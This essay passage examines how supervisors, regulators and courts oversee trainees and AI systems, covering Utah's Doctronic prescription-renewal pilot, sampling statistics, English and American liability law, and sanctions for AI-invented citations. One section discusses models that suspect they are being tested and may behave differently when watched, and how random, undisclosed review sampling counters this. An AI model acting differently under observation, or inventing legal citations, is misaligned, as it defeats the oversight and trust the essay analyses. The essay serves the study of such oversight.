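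Some accounts give higher figures. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that when the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. A third figure, 99.2%, comes from an earlier company study, separate from the pilot, that compared treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations.

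The 91% figure best estimates how often a doctor would have approved the system's recommendation unchanged. The choice of measure could decide whether a system advances. If Doctronic had to meet the newer pilots' 95% standard, it would fail if only the first doctor's opinion counted but pass if either doctor's approval was enough.

Even 91% may be close to what a human colleague would achieve. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, Utah state officials reported that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally carried mild risk.

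These results have other weaknesses. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has begun an independent review. They also judged each case from the information the system had collected, so if the system missed a failing kidney, they could miss it too and agree with the renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but it also reported weaknesses that outside testers had found by deliberately trying to misuse the system.

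#### Who is responsible

Under the agreement, Doctronic's doctors are named as prescribers on renewals that the AI handles. The licensing division agreed not to enforce several rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor just for being named, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the office or the division.

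The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals "are untouched", which is hard to reconcile with an agreement not to enforce some of them. In phase three, most renewals would also carry the name of a doctor who had never looked at the case, like the denials that Cigna's doctors signed in batches.

Suing Doctronic might have been harder than the agreement implied. In its terms of service, the company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In its May memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. It now tells patients that companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must have insurance that covers their AI or be able to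 pay claims themselves. Mello had warned in March that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injured a patient.

#### Where the pilot stands

Doctronic was still in phase one in mid-2026. The original agreement ran until October, and the office had to decide whether to continue the pilot after that. Nonalgorithmic described the pilot as running on 1 December 2026, so the state presumably extended it. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

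If Utah adopts the draft law, the reviews in Doctronic's later phases will not count as meaningful, because they happen after the renewal has gone out. The company could then enter those phases only under a temporary agreement like its current one. Officials have raised the possibility of something more permanent in their slides for the medical board, which list a state-monitored "digital residency" as part of one possible licensing system.

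### What 250 reviews can show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find nothing wrong with any of them. If the system makes an error in a fraction *p* of cases, and the errors are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1.2%.

The reviewers can rule out an error rate above about 1.2% with 95% confidence, but the system could still make about 12 errors in every 1,000 renewals.

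| True error rate | Chance of a clean record over 250 reviews | Chance over 1,250 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 200 | 29% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 88% |

A system that errs once in 1,000 cases has a 78% chance of passing 250 reviews without an error, and a 29% chance of passing the 1,250 reviews in the original first two phases. These reviews work well for stopping a bad system, but supervisors can hardly use them to distinguish a good system from an excellent one.

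Whether one error in 1,000 is acceptable depends on what the error does. A needless referral means an unnecessary conversation with a doctor, while renewing a blood thinner for somebody who is bleeding could kill them. The answer also depends on how often doctors make the same mistake when they renew prescriptions. The state would need that comparison most, and does not yet have it.

Under the original count, a group that made up a tenth of renewals would have had about 25 reviews, and a clean record over 25 cases rules out only error rates above 11%. With the change to 250 reviews per group, a clean record rules out error rates above about 1.2%, or about 2.4% if reviewers notice only half of the errors.

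Hospitals could not establish a resident's rate of rare errors from 250 cases either. Supervisors trust her anyway, partly because she calls when she is unsure and partly because they know from experience how a doctor's skill at one task carries over to another. An AI system that passes cases to a doctor is doing something at least roughly equivalent to calling. But experience is a much less reliable guide to how an AI system's skill at one task carries over to another.

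### When past performance stops being a guide

AI systems can be very good at one task and poor at another that seems similar. Suppose a system almost always gets blood-pressure prescriptions right but often makes mistakes with blood thinners. If most requests are for blood pressure, its overall record will look excellent, and an official who relied on that record would trust it too much with blood thinners.

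Entrustment suits this problem because it already grants trust one task at a time. But somebody has to decide how narrow a task should be. Utah began by treating prescription renewal as a single task, then divided it into groups of medicines and added extra questions for blood thinners. It learned from doctors and pharmacists where to draw some of these lines. They knew which drugs were dangerous for people, but would have known less about which cases were difficult for the AI.

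Even a narrow task can include rare cases that the system gets wrong. Suppose it mishandles a combination of two drugs that one patient in 500 takes. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 250 patients takes both, in which case the reviewers could not see the fault. The system might then make the same mistake with every patient who takes that combination. A doctor with the same gap in her knowledge would harm only her own patients, and a colleague might well catch the mistake. But once somebody discovers a fault in an AI system, its developer can correct it for everyone at once. Testers can also invent patients with unusual combinations of drugs instead of waiting for real ones.

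A more basic difficulty is that updates, even small ones, can change the system that earned the trust. After doctors found many referrals by Doctronic's AI overcautious, co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could help patients get their medicine sooner, but the 91% agreement rate applies to the system before any such tuning. The extra renewals would come from cases the system used to consider doubtful, where doctors might agree with it less often. Mello warns of a related danger, "scope creep," in which a vendor may be able to change an AI system considerably once people have accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again.

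Doctronic could test again after each change without using much of doctors' time. At five minutes each, 250 reviews would take a doctor about 21 hours. Doctronic could also run the new version on requests that doctors have already judged and send them only the cases where its answer has changed. Testing on old cases cannot catch every new fault, though, and some changes may come from an outside supplier whose model the product uses. Patil and colleagues therefore recommend recording which version was in use and when. Utah's draft law would also require hospitals to state which version of each tool they are running.

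Monthly samples provide a second check. Suppose an update raises the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100, and the system handles 2,000 renewals a month. If reviewers read a random 10% of them, there is an 87% chance that the first month's sample would include at least one error, though the reviewers would still have to recognise it. By the end of that month, the system would have made about 20 errors. A smaller decline would take much longer to detect.

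A good record under supervision may also be misleading if the system behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. When researchers test them, some models write in their reasoning that the situation may be a test. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence, just as an inspector learns less from a visit that the staff expected, though this does not show that the models would behave worse if they believed the situation was real.

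Human trainees also behave better when someone is watching. A supervisor who works with a resident for months will probably see her when she is tired or thinks nobody is looking, and will hear about her from nurses. Supervised practice gives people overseeing AI a similar advantage over formal tests. In phase one of the Utah pilot, the system handles real requests, and a patient's answers don't indicate whether a doctor will read the case. Developers can preserve this advantage in later phases by choosing the sample for review at random after the system has made its decision, and by not telling the system which phase it is in. These steps remove the easiest clue to whether a case will be reviewed, but a model could still behave well for a long time and then change.

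The remaining safeguard is the power to withdraw trust. Utah can end Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason. In Utah's newer treatment pilots, a severe harm or critical failure must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to approving every case. Patil and colleagues likewise advise medical schools to revise or retire an AI-supported activity when the model's behaviour changes.

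Withdrawal is harder when many people depend on the system. Suspending an AI system stops it for all its users on the same day, whereas a suspended doctor's patients go to other doctors. Returning to full review also requires enough doctors. If a company handles 2,000 renewals a month and reviews 10% of them, reviewing them all would take about 150 extra hours a month at five minutes each. A regulator could require the company to keep doctors available for this, but paying them would use up some of the savings from automation.

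## How the law makes supervisors answer for trainees

Supervisors who relax their checks accept that some errors will get through. When an error does harm, courts and professional bodies have to decide who pays for it and who faces discipline. They had settled many of these questions for human trainees before people began comparing AI systems to interns, though one was still in dispute in the English courts in March 2026.

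### Three ways to reach the employer or supervisor

Suppose the bakery owner sues over the lease with the wrong notice period. Her simplest argument is vicarious liability, which does not require any fault by the firm itself. She has to prove that the trainee was careless, worked for the firm, and made the error in the course of that work. A supervising solicitor who is also an employee is not liable on this ground.

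The client could also argue negligent supervision. The solicitor read only the first few pages of the lease before approving it, and a court would probably call that careless. This claim depends on the solicitor's own fault, so it would fail if she had read the whole lease with ordinary care. As her employer, the firm would normally pay for her carelessness too.

The firm might instead have sent the drafting to a freelance lawyer. English law does not normally make anyone vicariously liable for an independent contractor, but some duties are *non-delegable*. An organisation with such a duty may hand the work to somebody else, but it is still liable if they do it carelessly. The firm agreed to provide the client with careful legal work, and paying a freelancer does not release it from that agreement.

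A non-delegable duty can also exist without a contract. *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a ten-year-old girl who suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The Supreme Court held that the council had a duty to see that whoever ran the lesson took care. Lord Sumption said such duties are owed mainly to vulnerable or dependent people, such as pupils and patients, who are in an organisation's care and have no control over whom it uses to do the work. The organisation is liable only if the contractor was careless in the task that the organisation itself had taken on.

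| Route | Whose carelessness the claimant must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | The trainee's, or another employee's | The employer |
| Negligent supervision | The supervisor's | The supervisor, or more often the supervisor's employer |
| Non-delegable duty | That of whoever did the work, including a contractor | The organisation that owed the duty |

The usual reasons for these rules are control, ability to pay and the incentive to take care, but they do not support all three rules equally. Control is the best reason for blaming a supervisor, who could have read the lease or stopped the trainee, but it is a weaker reason for vicarious liability. In *Catholic Child Welfare Society v Various Claimants* (2012), Lord Phillips observed that many employers can now tell skilled employees what to do but not how to do it. For example, a hospital pays for a surgeon's negligence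 although none of its managers could have told the surgeon how to operate.

Claimants pursue employers and seldom trainees, partly because employers are usually insured and can pay. Ability to pay cannot justify the rule alone, or courts could hold any rich bystander liable. Lord Phillips also pointed out that the employee works for the employer's benefit and that the employer created the risk by giving the employee the work.

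Vicarious liability gives a law firm a reason to set sensible workloads, because the firm must pay for a solicitor's negligence even if nobody proves that she had too much work. A court can find out whether she read a lease, but will struggle to judge whether the firm gave her too many to read. Non-delegable duties similarly discourage an organisation from choosing the cheapest contractor and leaving the injured person to sue a company with no money.

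### The learner's standard of care

None of these routes frees the trainee from liability. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), Mrs Weston was learning to drive with a friend, Mr Nettleship, who had first checked that her insurance covered him. She panicked after turning a bend and did not straighten the wheel, according to E-Law Resources' *Nettleship v Weston*. He grabbed the handbrake and tried to steer, but the car hit a lamp post and he fractured his knee.

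The Court of Appeal held Mrs Weston to the standard of a competent and experienced driver. Lord Denning accepted that a learner may be doing her best, but said that "his incompetent best is not good enough". He said a learner might not be morally at fault, but the risk should fall on her because she was insured. Mr Nettleship recovered half his damages, because he had shared control of the car and the court considered him equally to blame for the crash.

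A single standard protects people who cannot know how experienced someone is. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) adds that it saves courts from having to adjust the duty to each defendant's experience. But Mr Nettleship did know that his driver was a beginner. For some years Australian law treated such knowledge as a reason to expect less of a learner when the injured person was her supervisor. The High Court of Australia abandoned that exception in 2008, in a case about a teenage driver and the man supervising him.

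Supervisors also have duties to learners. According to Mondaq's *Sweeney v Thornton*, a New South Wales judge held in 2010, in a case brought by a learner driver, that a supervising driver must keep giving instructions as conditions change and must tell a learner who approaches a corner too fast to slow down.

English courts treat junior doctors much like learner drivers, except that they compare the doctor with a reasonably competent holder of the same post. A first-year doctor therefore does not have to know everything a consultant knows. In *FB v Princess Alexandra Hospital NHS Trust* (2017), a Court of Appeal case, a junior doctor in an emergency department examined a one-year-old girl at about five in the morning and sent her home. The girl's parents had called for help because her eyes were rolling, but the doctor never found out why they had called. The girl had a serious infection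 that left her with deafness and brain damage.

The trial judge thought a consultant would have asked the right question but that this was too much to expect of a junior. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because doctors learn to take a patient's history early in medical school and no expert had said the question was beyond a junior. The doctor's age, 25, and relative inexperience made no difference. The hospital trust was liable for giving the post to someone who had not shown the skill it required.

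Trainees rarely pay these damages themselves, though English law allows an employer to recover the money from them. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The House of Lords allowed the company, whose insurers had brought the claim in its name, to recover the father's compensation from the son. British insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or deliberate misconduct.

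### When a trainee asks for a check

A trainee who lacks the skill for a task can often meet the legal standard of care by asking someone who has it. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor was caring for Martin Wilsher, a baby born almost three months early. The doctor put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave false readings of the oxygen in the baby's blood. He asked a registrar, a more senior doctor, to check. The registrar missed the mistake on the X-ray and repeated it some hours later when he replaced the catheter. Martin lost most of his sight.

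The Court of Appeal ruled in 1986 that the registrar was negligent but the junior doctor was not, because the junior doctor had asked for the check. According to *Healthcare Professional Standards in Pandemic Conditions*, Lord Justice Glidewell reasoned that inexperienced doctors should seek advice where necessary, and that those who do will very probably have met their legal duty. The health authority was vicariously liable for the registrar. The judges disagreed on the standard for junior doctors, and one would have made more allowance for inexperience.

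In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), the House of Lords left the finding of negligence in place but ordered a new trial on whether the excess oxygen had caused the baby's blindness, which premature babies can develop for other reasons. Even when everyone agrees that a supervisor failed to check properly, the claimant still has to prove that the failure caused the harm.

Consulting a senior protects a trainee only if the senior gets the information needed to check the decision. In 2019 a Scottish court considered the death of a 77-year-old woman whom a junior hospital doctor had sent home after consulting the on-call consultant. The health board relied on a textbook passage much like Glidewell's reasoning, but the judge was "unconvinced by the argument", according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *George Andrews v Greater Glasgow Health Board [2019] CSOH 31* (2019). Mondaq's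 *Consulting a consultant* explains that the consultant had agreed based on an inaccurate account of how well the patient could cope at home. The consultant's approval did not discharge the junior doctor's own duty to the patient.

The two cases are reasonably consistent. The registrar in *Wilsher* had the X-ray and could see everything the junior doctor could, whereas the Scottish consultant relied on what a junior doctor told him.

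### When American lawyers answer for their juniors

Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted with changes, discipline depends on what the supervisor did or knew, whereas vicarious liability does not.

Rule 5.1 covers lawyers who supervise other lawyers. Partners and managers must make reasonable efforts to put measures in place so that everyone in the firm follows the rules, and a direct supervisor must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the junior does. Cognella's *A Lawyer's Obligation to Supervise Their Subordinates* lists three situations in which a lawyer is also responsible for a colleague's violation: the lawyer ordered it, approved it while knowing the facts, or, as a manager or direct supervisor, learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. For example, if a supervisor discovers that a junior misled the other side in a negotiation,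 *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 5.1* requires both of them to correct the false impression.

Solicitors who never look at a junior's work breach the duty to make reasonable efforts, even if they might escape a rule that depends on knowledge. A lawyer who supervised sensibly does not breach that duty just because a junior did something wrong. The Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) states that a lawyer has no disciplinary liability for a subordinate's conduct except under the supervision rules and a general rule on misconduct.

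Under Rule 5.2, acting on orders is no defence in itself, but a junior lawyer does not break the rules by following a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question of professional duty. Suppose a firm wants to act for two companies whose interests may conflict. The junior thinks the firm should refuse, but the partner considers the point and reasonably concludes that it may accept. The junior may follow the partner's decision, because somebody has to decide and the partner has the authority. If only one answer is reasonable, both lawyers have to follow it, so a partner's approval would not make it acceptable to cite a case that does not exist.

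Rule 5.3, which lawyers tend to cite in debates about AI, sets similar duties for supervising paralegals, investigators and other nonlawyers, including those outside the firm. Under its official commentary, lawyers should allow for these helpers' lack of legal training and the fact that they are not subject to professional discipline. In that respect, Rule 5.3 fits AI better than Rule 5.1 does.

### Mazur and the meaning of real supervision

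In England and Wales, only authorised people, such as solicitors, may "carry on the conduct of litigation", which includes starting a court case. Anyone else who does so commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Law firms have nonetheless long relied on unqualified staff to prepare and file claims. In *CILEX and others v Mazur and others* (2026), usually known as *Mazur*, the Court of Appeal decided whether this practice is lawful.

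The case began when a law firm hired a second firm to recover more than £50,000 in fees that Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart had refused to pay. Peter Middleton, the second firm's head of commercial litigation, filed the claim online. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves throughout, discovered that he had no certificate to practise as a solicitor and argued that he had acted unlawfully. His supervisor, Robert Ashall, had a certificate and said that he discussed individual cases with Middleton regularly and met him every month to review his work.

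The Solicitors Regulation Authority first wrote that Middleton had done nothing wrong, but in the High Court it took the opposite view of the law, as did the Law Society, which represents solicitors. Mr Justice Sheldon agreed with them in September 2025. He held that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under a solicitor's supervision.

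This caused difficulty for many firms. Some employed staff who had run cases for years, and charities known as law centres had up to five caseworkers for each solicitor. CILEX, the professional body for legal executives, joined the case to appeal because most of its members were not individually authorised to conduct litigation.

In the Court of Appeal, the Law Society first argued that a solicitor always had to approve documents before anyone filed them, even if a deadline was about to expire and nobody could reach the solicitor. The regulator then accepted that a firm with rigorous controls could file simple debt claims without a solicitor seeing each one, and the Law Society adopted this exception. CILEX replied that this conceded its main point, because an unauthorised person could then start a case without prior approval.

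The court allowed the appeal on 31 March 2026. Sir Colin Birss distinguished the tasks of litigation from "carrying on" litigation, which means directing, controlling and being responsible for those tasks. In paragraph 187 he held that an unauthorised person may lawfully perform any of the tasks on behalf of an authorised individual, provided that individual "retains responsibility" for them. The solicitor is then the one carrying on the litigation. The solicitor also keeps the professional duties to maintain proper standards, serve the client's interests and be independent before the court, so formal responsibility is not enough.

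The same paragraph requires "proper direction, management supervision and control". How much supervision this takes depends on the circumstances. Some steps will need approval in advance, but in routine work, holding regular meetings and reading a sample may be enough. Utah's draft law on clinical AI is stricter and would not count reading a sample as a review.

Birss relied partly on history. Solicitors had delegated to clerks since Victorian times, and he found no sign that Parliament meant to end the practice when it passed the Legal Services Act 2007. He also discussed *Myers v Elman* (1940), in which a solicitor who was sometimes away for weeks had left a case to his managing clerk. The House of Lords held the solicitor answerable to the court for the clerk's misconduct, although he had taken no part in it.

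However, a solicitor cannot stay away indefinitely. CILEX accepted that a solicitor who took a year's sabbatical would not really be responsible for cases that staff ran in the meantime. Lady Justice Andrews added that the question is whether the unauthorised person is "in truth acting on behalf of the authorised individual". If not, they commit the offence. A solicitor who supervises in name only may therefore expose the unauthorised person to prosecution, though that person has a defence if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that they were committing an offence. Civil Litigation Brief's *Mazur Matters 58* (2026) advises firms to keep full records of their supervision.

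The court left the details of supervision to the regulators, setting no ratio of staff to solicitors and no sample size. It also declined to list every task that counts as litigation. Giving legal advice, writing to the other side and gathering evidence probably do not count, but judges have disagreed about whether preparing a witness statement does. Coupland (2026) confirmed in *Mazur* that nobody would appeal, so the decision stands.

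### Bawa-Garba and the consultant

Employers usually pay civil claims, but criminal courts try individuals, so a trainee can bear much more of the blame. In February 2011, six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the trainee paediatrician in charge of his care that day, was in her sixth year of specialist training and had recently returned from more than a year's maternity leave. She first thought he had a stomach infection. A chest X-ray showing pneumonia was ready around midday, but she did not look at it until about three, and he received antibiotics an hour later.

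She was covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure delayed test results. The consultant on call was teaching elsewhere until late afternoon. When he arrived, she told him Jack's seriously abnormal blood results, and he wrote them down. She did not ask him to examine Jack, and he did not. He later told the court that he would have expected her to stress the results.

In 2015 a jury convicted Bawa-Garba and a nurse of gross negligence manslaughter, and Bawa-Garba received a suspended prison sentence. Prosecutors did not charge the consultant or the hospital trust, although the trust's own investigation had found failings in the system as well as in individual care.

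Many doctors thought the consultant and the hospital had escaped their share of the blame. A consultant can recognise dangerous blood results without a trainee stressing them, and the hospital had given Bawa-Garba too much to do. But she was an experienced trainee who had seen alarming results in the morning and could have telephoned a consultant. Both arguments have merit, and accepting the first does not mean she treated Jack well. She gave her senior the numbers, as a careful trainee should, but she did not clearly ask for a check, which is what helped the junior doctor in *Wilsher*.

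In the disciplinary proceedings, a tribunal suspended her for a year rather than removing her from the register, partly because of the hospital's failings. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, wanted her removed, and in January 2018 the High Court agreed, ruling that the tribunal had not respected the jury's verdict. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August. It explained that the jury had decided whether she was guilty, while the tribunal had to decide what was needed to protect the public and could consider both the hospital's failings and the low risk that she would repeat her mistakes. In 2019 another tribunal allowed her to return to work under supervision.

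### The second person

In all these cases at least two people could have been at fault, and the law divided the blame between them. Mr Nettleship recovered half his damages from Mrs Weston and lost the other half because he was partly at fault. If an AI system had drafted the bakery lease, the solicitor would have had no trainee to share the blame with, so she would probably have borne more of it.

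Vicarious liability would not have helped the client either, because it depends on a wrong by an employee, and the law does not treat an AI system as a person who can commit one. For this reason, some scholars have proposed extending the rule to AI. The firm's contract with the client applies more easily to AI output, since the firm owes careful work whatever tool it uses. But if the solicitor had checked the draft with reasonable care and still missed the error, the firm might not have broken the contract.

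Discipline also gives trainees a reason to be careful when nobody is looking. Paralegals fall outside professional discipline in most of the United States, but they can still lose their jobs or be sued. The Court of Appeal could more comfortably let solicitors read only a sample of routine work because the people doing it have something to lose. An AI system has nothing to lose, so a reviewer who samples its output has to rely more on what the sample shows.

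At the end of *FB*, after ruling against the junior doctor, Lord Justice Jackson wrote that doctors who fall short should not lose heart, because "those who have learnt from past mistakes often have even more to offer". A hospital that keeps such a doctor may benefit from what the doctor learned from a costly error. It gets a similar benefit from an AI system's error only if somebody, usually the developer, finds out about the error and changes the system.

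## How courts and professional bodies treat AI-assisted work

Most court decisions about AI-assisted professional work concern lawyers who cited cases that do not exist. Such errors are unusually easy to catch, because lawyers have good reason to look up the cases cited against their clients, and the judge may look them up too. A lease doesn't get the same scrutiny, since the landlord's lawyer would have had no reason to point out a notice clause that hurt the bakery owner. The decisions are therefore good evidence of how judges treat a failure to check, but not of how many AI errors go unnoticed in legal work that never reaches a court.

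### The unchecked grounds in *Munir*

The Upper Tribunal's immigration decision about false citations concerned two solicitors. The tribunal used its power to examine the conduct of lawyers who appear before it, known as the *Hamid* jurisdiction after a 2012 case. It decided the matter in November 2025 but published the decision some time later, according to the Law Gazette.

The more serious of the two cases, *Munir*, concerned a Pakistani student, Fiza Munir, whom the Home Office had refused permission to stay in Britain. In June 2025 a firm called City Law Practice asked the tribunal to review the refusal. The claim form named Zubair Rasheed as the solicitor. It came with twenty pages of legal argument, called the grounds, which no individual had signed.

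Judge Blundell read the papers in August and could not find four of the cases cited. One was a garbled version of his own decision, with the wrong court and a ruling the decision did not contain. He ordered the firm's compliance officer, Rasheed, to say who had written the grounds.

Rasheed replied that a part-time trainee had drafted them from an outdated template, practitioners' blogs and personal notes. He said his own checks had lapsed because he was caring for his mother after a stroke. But according to the medical evidence, she was in hospital in August, two months after the firm filed the claim. At the hearing he first described the trainee as a "very junior caseworker". Under further questioning, he said the trainee was his brother and practised law in Pakistan.

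His account of the firm's procedures was no better. He said staff had no means of using AI, but the judges pointed out that anyone with access to Google can use it. He offered to show them a spreadsheet of who had worked on each case, but it had no entry for Munir's. He then said the firm would have deleted the entry in March, three months before it filed her claim. He could not reliably say how many other cases his brother had worked on.

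The tribunal accepted that Rasheed had fifteen years of unblemished practice and genuinely regretted what had happened. It still referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority because of the false citations and because he had failed to supervise his brother in this case and an unknown number of others. His unsatisfactory evidence strengthened the case for referral, so *Munir* is an imperfect guide to how the tribunal would treat a candid supervisor who had not read the grounds. But the judges warned that a failure to make appropriate checks would likely lead to a referral.

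The second solicitor, Tahir Mohammed, had written his own grounds and cited one case that did not exist. He first denied "unequivocally" using a tool like ChatGPT. After checking his browsing history, he concluded that he had probably used the AI mode of Google's search engine without noticing. The judges tried Google's AI and, by rewording their question, got several different but plausible panels of appeal judges for the imaginary case. They would have referred Mohammed too, but he had already reported himself.

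The tribunal has since changed its judicial review claim form to require the lawyer to sign a statement that every authority cited exists, can be found from its citation, and supports the point for which it is cited. Anyone who signs this when a cited case is false should ordinarily expect a referral. Both solicitors filed their documents before the change, so neither had signed such a statement. Under the new form, a solicitor in Rasheed's position would have personally vouched for each case, and explaining afterwards that he had relied on a trainee would not help him much.

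### The duty to develop a junior

In paragraph 37 of the decision, the judges treated a trainee's errors and ChatGPT's alike, but in paragraph 38 they thought a lax supervisor was likely to be more culpable because he also fails to help the junior develop. That reason applies in *Munir*, which involved a junior. Rasheed accepted that his brother had relied on AI-generated citations, and a supervisor who had looked them up could have shown him how to check them.

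If the trainee's lost training is the only ground for extra blame, a solicitor who files a ChatGPT draft unread is less culpable than one who files a trainee's draft unread. This is odd, because relying on the trainee is easier to excuse. A trainee has studied law and has a career to protect, whereas the High Court had already warned that freely available AI tools "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research".

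A supervisor might be said to develop software by correcting it. A correction made in one chat usually does nothing for other users, but some systems store corrections and apply them later, as the Digital Apprentice would. A solicitor who never corrected such a system would leave it worse than it could have been. The firm's later clients would lose by this, while the software has no interest in becoming a lawyer, so any duty to correct it would be owed to those clients.

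Paragraph 38 therefore does not extend to software. A better reason to blame a lawyer who files an AI draft unread is that relying on it was unreasonable, and this reason weakens as the tool becomes more reliable.

### *Ayinde* and the mislabelled tin

The warning about AI tools comes from *Ayinde*, a High Court decision of June 2025 that the tribunal followed in both of its cases. *Ayinde* also dealt with two sets of lawyers. In the first case, a barrister, Sarah Forey, had cited non-existent cases in a claim against a London council. She refused to accept that she had acted improperly, arguing that the legal principles were sound and that she could have cited other cases for them. The court heard this compared to putting the wrong label on a tin with the right product inside.

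The judges replied that this "entirely misses the point", and that Forey could have checked the cases on the National Archives' website or in the library of her Inn of Court. The Upper Tribunal later explained that the label matters because a judge who does not recognise a case will look for it, and so lose time that other cases needed.

In the second case, the client had used AI to do the legal research himself, and his solicitor relied on it even though the client was paying for the solicitor's knowledge of the law. The court referred lawyers from both cases to their regulators. Because Forey was very junior, it also wanted her regulator to consider whether those responsible for her training had supervised her properly and given her suitable work. *Ayinde* thus dealt first with the person who had put her name to the document and then with her supervisors, unlike *Munir*, which started with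 the supervisor and hardly dealt with the drafter.

### How American judges divide the blame

In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a document certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on, a duty she cannot pass to a colleague. Judges must therefore consider each signer separately, so their decisions are a useful record of how they compare lawyers who draft carelessly with those who sign a colleague's draft without checking it properly.

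The fullest example is *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), a patent case in the US District Court for the District of Kansas. Five lawyers had signed two briefs containing false quotations and citations. The drafter, a patent lawyer with more than thirty years' experience, had turned to ChatGPT while two close relatives were dying. He asked it to act as a judge and write an order in his client's favour, with supporting case law. He put the results into the briefs without checking them and did not tell his colleagues where they came from.

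The judge found that all five lawyers had broken Rule 11 but based each one's penalty on their part in the filing. The breakdown below comes from the court's order and Graphic Online's *US judge fines lawyers $12,000 over AI-generated ‘hallucinated’ court filings*.

| Part in the filing | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Drafted with ChatGPT and checked nothing | $5,000, loss of permission to appear in the court, and an order to report himself to his state regulators |
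| Led the case and signed without reading | $3,000, and an order to set up checking procedures at his firm |
| Signed without reading | $3,000 |
| Read the briefs as local counsel but did not check the citations | $1,000 |
| Made small edits as the junior lawyer, with no instructions to review the substance | None |

The lawyers who had not read the briefs argued that their firm banned AI and that they had no reason to suspect a lawyer from another firm of using it. The judge was unimpressed. A ban without training or verification would not prevent this from happening again, especially when the firm worked with outsiders the ban did not cover. The lawyers also would have found the errors if they had opened the cited cases, even if they knew nothing about ChatGPT. Leslie Levin, a law professor, told the ABA Journal for *Lack of oversight may be why younger lawyers use fake AI citations* that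 a lawyer generally cannot tell from a brief whether AI helped write it.

Other judges have used similar scales. The Kansas decision cites a Wyoming case from 2025, *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, in which the drafter paid $3,000 and the other signers $1,000 each. In *Mattox*, an Oklahoma case from the same year, the drafter paid $3,000 and a lawyer who signed without reviewing paid $1,000. A third lawyer, who was on the case but had not signed, paid $2,000, more than the lawyer who signed without reviewing.

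Judges agree less about local counsel, the lawyers who file documents for colleagues from out of state. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge spared local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. The Kansas local counsel had also received his drafts on the day they were due, but he paid $1,000.

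Bloomberg Law reported in *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) that a judge in Pennsylvania ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal charity and another to share his firm's new AI policy with a local lawyers' group as a lesson to others.

In the American cases, the drafter usually paid the most, whereas the Upper Tribunal thought the supervisor was likely to be more culpable. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Kansas drafter was a senior lawyer whom nobody was training. The only junior was not penalized, because his superiors had put him in what the judge called an "untenable position". *Smith v. Farwell*, a 2024 Massachusetts case, is closer to *Munir*. A lawyer blamed false citations on an associate and two recent graduates who had worked on the brief. The judge accepted that he was remorseful but ordered him to pay $2,000.

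The American reasoning also applies more easily to AI. Rule 11 makes the signer responsible for her own inquiry, whether a partner, a trainee or a program wrote the draft, so courts can apply it without a theory of what a supervisor owes the drafter.

### How many cases there have been

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the database held 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. A copy from early May 2026 lists 1,398, and the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) puts the total at 1,545 on 4 June.

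By these figures, the database grew by an average of about five decisions a day in the first five months of 2026, up from under two a day in 2025. Some of the rise may come from judges and opponents looking harder for false citations and from readers sending Charlotin more cases. The count also leaves out false citations that nobody noticed.

*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents by late October 2026. Lee, a barrister, provisionally attributes 64% of them to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. He knew of only two or three such cases in February 2025 and had expected better technology to make the problem minor by now.

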